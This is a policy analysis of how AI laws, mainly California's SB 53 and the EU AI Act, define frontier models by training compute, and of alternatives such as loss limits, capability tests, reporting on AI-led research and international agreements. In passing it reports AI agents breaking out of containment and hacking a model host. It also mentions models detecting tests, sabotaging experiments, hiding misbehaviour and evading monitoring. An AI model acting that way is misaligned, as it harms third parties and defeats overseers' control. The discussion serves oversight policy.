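The California Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions and send recommendations to the legislature. Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code sets the first deadline at 1 January 2027. If legislators passed an ordinary bill in response during 2027, it would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. It could take effect sooner only if it passed with a two-thirds majority.

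Policymakers did not expect these thresholds to last. The AI Act's preamble calls 10²⁵ operations an "initial threshold" and gives better algorithms as a reason to adjust it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶, directed the Commerce Department to replace that figure with its own criteria and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may become dangerous enough to need further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it concentrated on the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

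### How quickly 10²⁶ goes out of date

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If an ability costs 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it costs

10²⁶ / 6^t

The last column of the table shows what would happen if algorithms improved twice as fast, which means 36-fold a year.

| Time from now | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Operations needed, 36-fold a year |
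|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Six months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold in about 15 months. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a reader could therefore have calculated that by the end of 2026, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one that had needed 10²⁶ at the time of signing. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from past models, so this calculation may also stop holding if AI takes over the search for better algorithms.

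The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) noted the opposite problem, that as companies bought more computing power, more models could cross the compute threshold and bring more developers under the law. Both predictions can be right, because they concern different purposes. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew if they wanted to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improved if they wanted to cover every model above a given level of danger.

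### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms and wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. This weakens one argument for compute thresholds, which is that outsiders can check whether a model exceeds them.

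According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well be above the threshold.

If at least one of Anthropic's models was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a "large" one. It still has to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. But the law does not require a transparency report before Anthropic releases a model below the threshold, and an incident involving that model would not count as one involving a frontier model. The law would not apply at all to a company that had kept all of its models below 10²⁶, however capable they were. The company's revenue would not change this,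 because the revenue criterion applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

The EU covers more of these models, because its presumption applies to any that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Some may have used fewer than 10²⁵. Kaplan wrote that many were considerably below 10²⁶ but gave no figures for individual models. The AI Act still applies to a model below the EU threshold if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, taking into account its test results, independence and number of users. The EU's definition also counts operations used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's does not mention. A developer that trains a small model on the output of a large one may therefore have to count more operations in the EU.

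The reference to the most advanced models never needs updating. But it defines models relative to each other, so a model that was dangerous last year could drop out of the definition merely because newer ones are better, and this would happen sooner if progress were faster.

SB 53 has also missed an important event for reasons other than its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state decided that the incident did not have to be reported. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that.

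### Limits based on loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the loss directly instead of the operations used to reduce it. Under his proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and none would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining.

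Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his evidence. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's AECI index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and the tests used different settings.

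METR estimated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, without a similar acceleration in measured ability. So the relation between loss and ability has already changed, and researchers disagree about why.

A limit could also change the relation it relies on, as the Lucas critique would predict. Kaplan warns that companies limited only on pretraining loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with measurements of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI. This would be harder to exploit, but it would lack the single number that made compute attractive to lawmakers.

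### Capability tests and lists of traits

A law could apply to models that show dangerous abilities in tests, however many operations their training used. Such a law would rely on a forecast that good tests will exist when they are needed. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit. Once a test is too easy, it can no longer show this. If progress speeds up, models will outgrow tests faster, while a new test may still take months to build.

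A test also comes late, since the model already exists by then and its developer may be using it internally. Compute can't replace the test, but it can show, before training ends, which models to test.

Another approach is to ban AI with particular traits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Legislators have to predict which traits come before superintelligence, and in what order. That November, *Reason* magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the list already covers existing systems. A list could also fail by omitting the trait that matters. Faster progress leaves less time between the first listed trait and superintelligence, so legislators have good reason to list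 traits that appear early, even if that bans some harmless systems.

### Reporting how much research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could report to governments. The metrics are meant to measure how much research AI does, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, and whether people can still supervise the work. The paper uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the supervision that research needs and the supervision it gets.

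They suggest four metrics as a starting point for confidential reports to governments:

- how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as which large training runs to start
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour
- how companies divide computing power among research, training and other uses
- the share of research spending that goes on computing power and not on people

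The last one is easy to calculate. A company that spends $6 billion on computing power and $4 billion on researchers has a capital share of 60%. If AI let it halve its spending on researchers, the share would rise to 75%. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, even without automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that each metric is imperfect and recommend using several together. For instance, growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if errors in AI's work were also becoming more common.

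One of the other metrics is the yearly fall in the number of operations needed to reach a given score, which is the rate in the calculation above. Regulators who received it regularly could revise compute thresholds using current data, without waiting for outside researchers to estimate it from published models.

Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI leads, the supervision of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimates, relying on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share doubled at least 4.7 times in those six months. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so this trend also has to end soon, and an annual report could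 miss most of it.

Reporting relies less on forecasts than the other options do. Its main assumption is that the figures will change early enough for somebody to respond before serious harm occurs. Reporting won't slow anything down by itself. Companies also control the evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of it from METR's public assessment. Confidential reports to governments would reduce that problem, though the public would have to trust the officials who read them.

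### Limits on research, and rules for companies

California may go further than reporting. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that would let it order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI designing its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Amodei wants a federal "speed limit" to prevent recursive self-improvement.

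A rule that applied only when there was no human input would be based on the assumption that full automation is the dangerous step. As METR told Anthropic, AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company could keep one person approving each design, stay outside the definition and still move very fast.

A regulator could instead limit the computing power that a company uses for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit might work even if AI did most of the thinking. This relies on a forecast that experiments will keep needing a lot of compute. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for ten experiments of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the same limit allows the equivalent of 60 such experiments after one year and 360 after two. The limit would therefore have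 to keep falling, and fall faster if progress sped up. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from serving customers, which uses the same chips.

Regulating whole companies removes the need to count the operations used to train each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with annual spending on AI research as one possible criterion. A company that spent more than the limit would be covered even if it trained all its models efficiently, as Anthropic seems to have done.

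The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, includes training compute above 10²⁶ operations among its measures of a company's size. A new state commission could adjust this threshold. The other measures include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than $500 million a year spent on AI research. To be covered, a company would also need AI systems above a level of ability set by the commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

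These criteria assume that only rich companies will build dangerous AI. For the next year or two, they will probably work better than a fixed number of operations, because staff, data and experiments all cost money even when the final training run is cheap. But as costs fall, smaller companies will eventually be able to afford to build AI with the same abilities, and faster progress will make this happen sooner. Revenue is a particularly slow measure. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would not count as large.

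### International agreements

Countries could agree in advance on limits that take effect only when a trigger is reached. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed a treaty like this in 2024. Governments would halt unsafe training once AI came close to escaping human control. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that conditional commitments suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress. But countries would still have to agree on whether the trigger had been reached, and they would face the same weaknesses in capability tests. Open Philanthropy warned that the tests were not on track to do what people expected of them.

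Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a trigger, while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan relies less on measuring AI, but it requires judging the Chinese government's intentions.

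Any agreement also has to be enforceable, and most proposals would have inspectors monitor large groups of chips. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals. An AI chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in three months, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 32,000 chips. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, training a model of the same ability in the same time would take about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. If progress were twice as fast, with efficiency rising 36-fold each year, it would take only 25 chips after two years. Inspectors can probably find a data centre with 32,000 chips, but 25 would fit in an ordinary office.

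Because monitoring takes time to set up, countries could install it first and make only the limits conditional. This costs more if the trigger is never reached, but it greatly shortens the agreement's lead time.

### Fixed or adjustable?

With a simple numerical threshold, a company can tell whether a law applies before it spends money on training, a small company can rule itself out at almost no cost, and there is little to argue about in court. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 for similar reasons, though it adds that SB 53's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

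SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. All three criteria favour a measure like compute over tests of ability. Kaplan's remark about mistaken public estimates suggests that compute is harder for outsiders to verify than lawmakers assumed.

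The main argument against letting officials change the number is that companies will lobby them each time and an unelected body could greatly extend the law. But fixed numbers come from lobbying too. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists changes legislators made to address opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. The yearly recommendations replaced that power. According to LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year.

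Opponents of regulation in California thus won a higher threshold and made it harder to change. Delay favors them, because falling training costs reduce the law's coverage while legislators do nothing. The EU's procedure is faster, but the Commission must first decide to begin it, and the cost of a given ability still falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 during the three to six months allowed for objections.

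A law could reverse the effect of delay by scheduling cuts to its own compute threshold. The threshold might fall to a sixth of its previous level every January unless officials found that algorithms had improved more slowly. Companies would know the threshold years in advance, and those that wanted a higher one would have to produce evidence. The schedule would be too slow if progress accelerated, so officials would also need the power to cover a particular model based on its capabilities, a power the Commission already has. To spare small developers, the law could apply the lower threshold only to companies above a certain size, measured by research spending as well as revenue.

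As a simpler first step, California could lower its threshold to 10²⁵ to match the EU's, since many companies already have to count operations for the EU. At the sixfold rate, this would offset about 15 months of better algorithms. An ordinary bill would take at least a year to come into force, so most of that gain would be gone before the new threshold applied.
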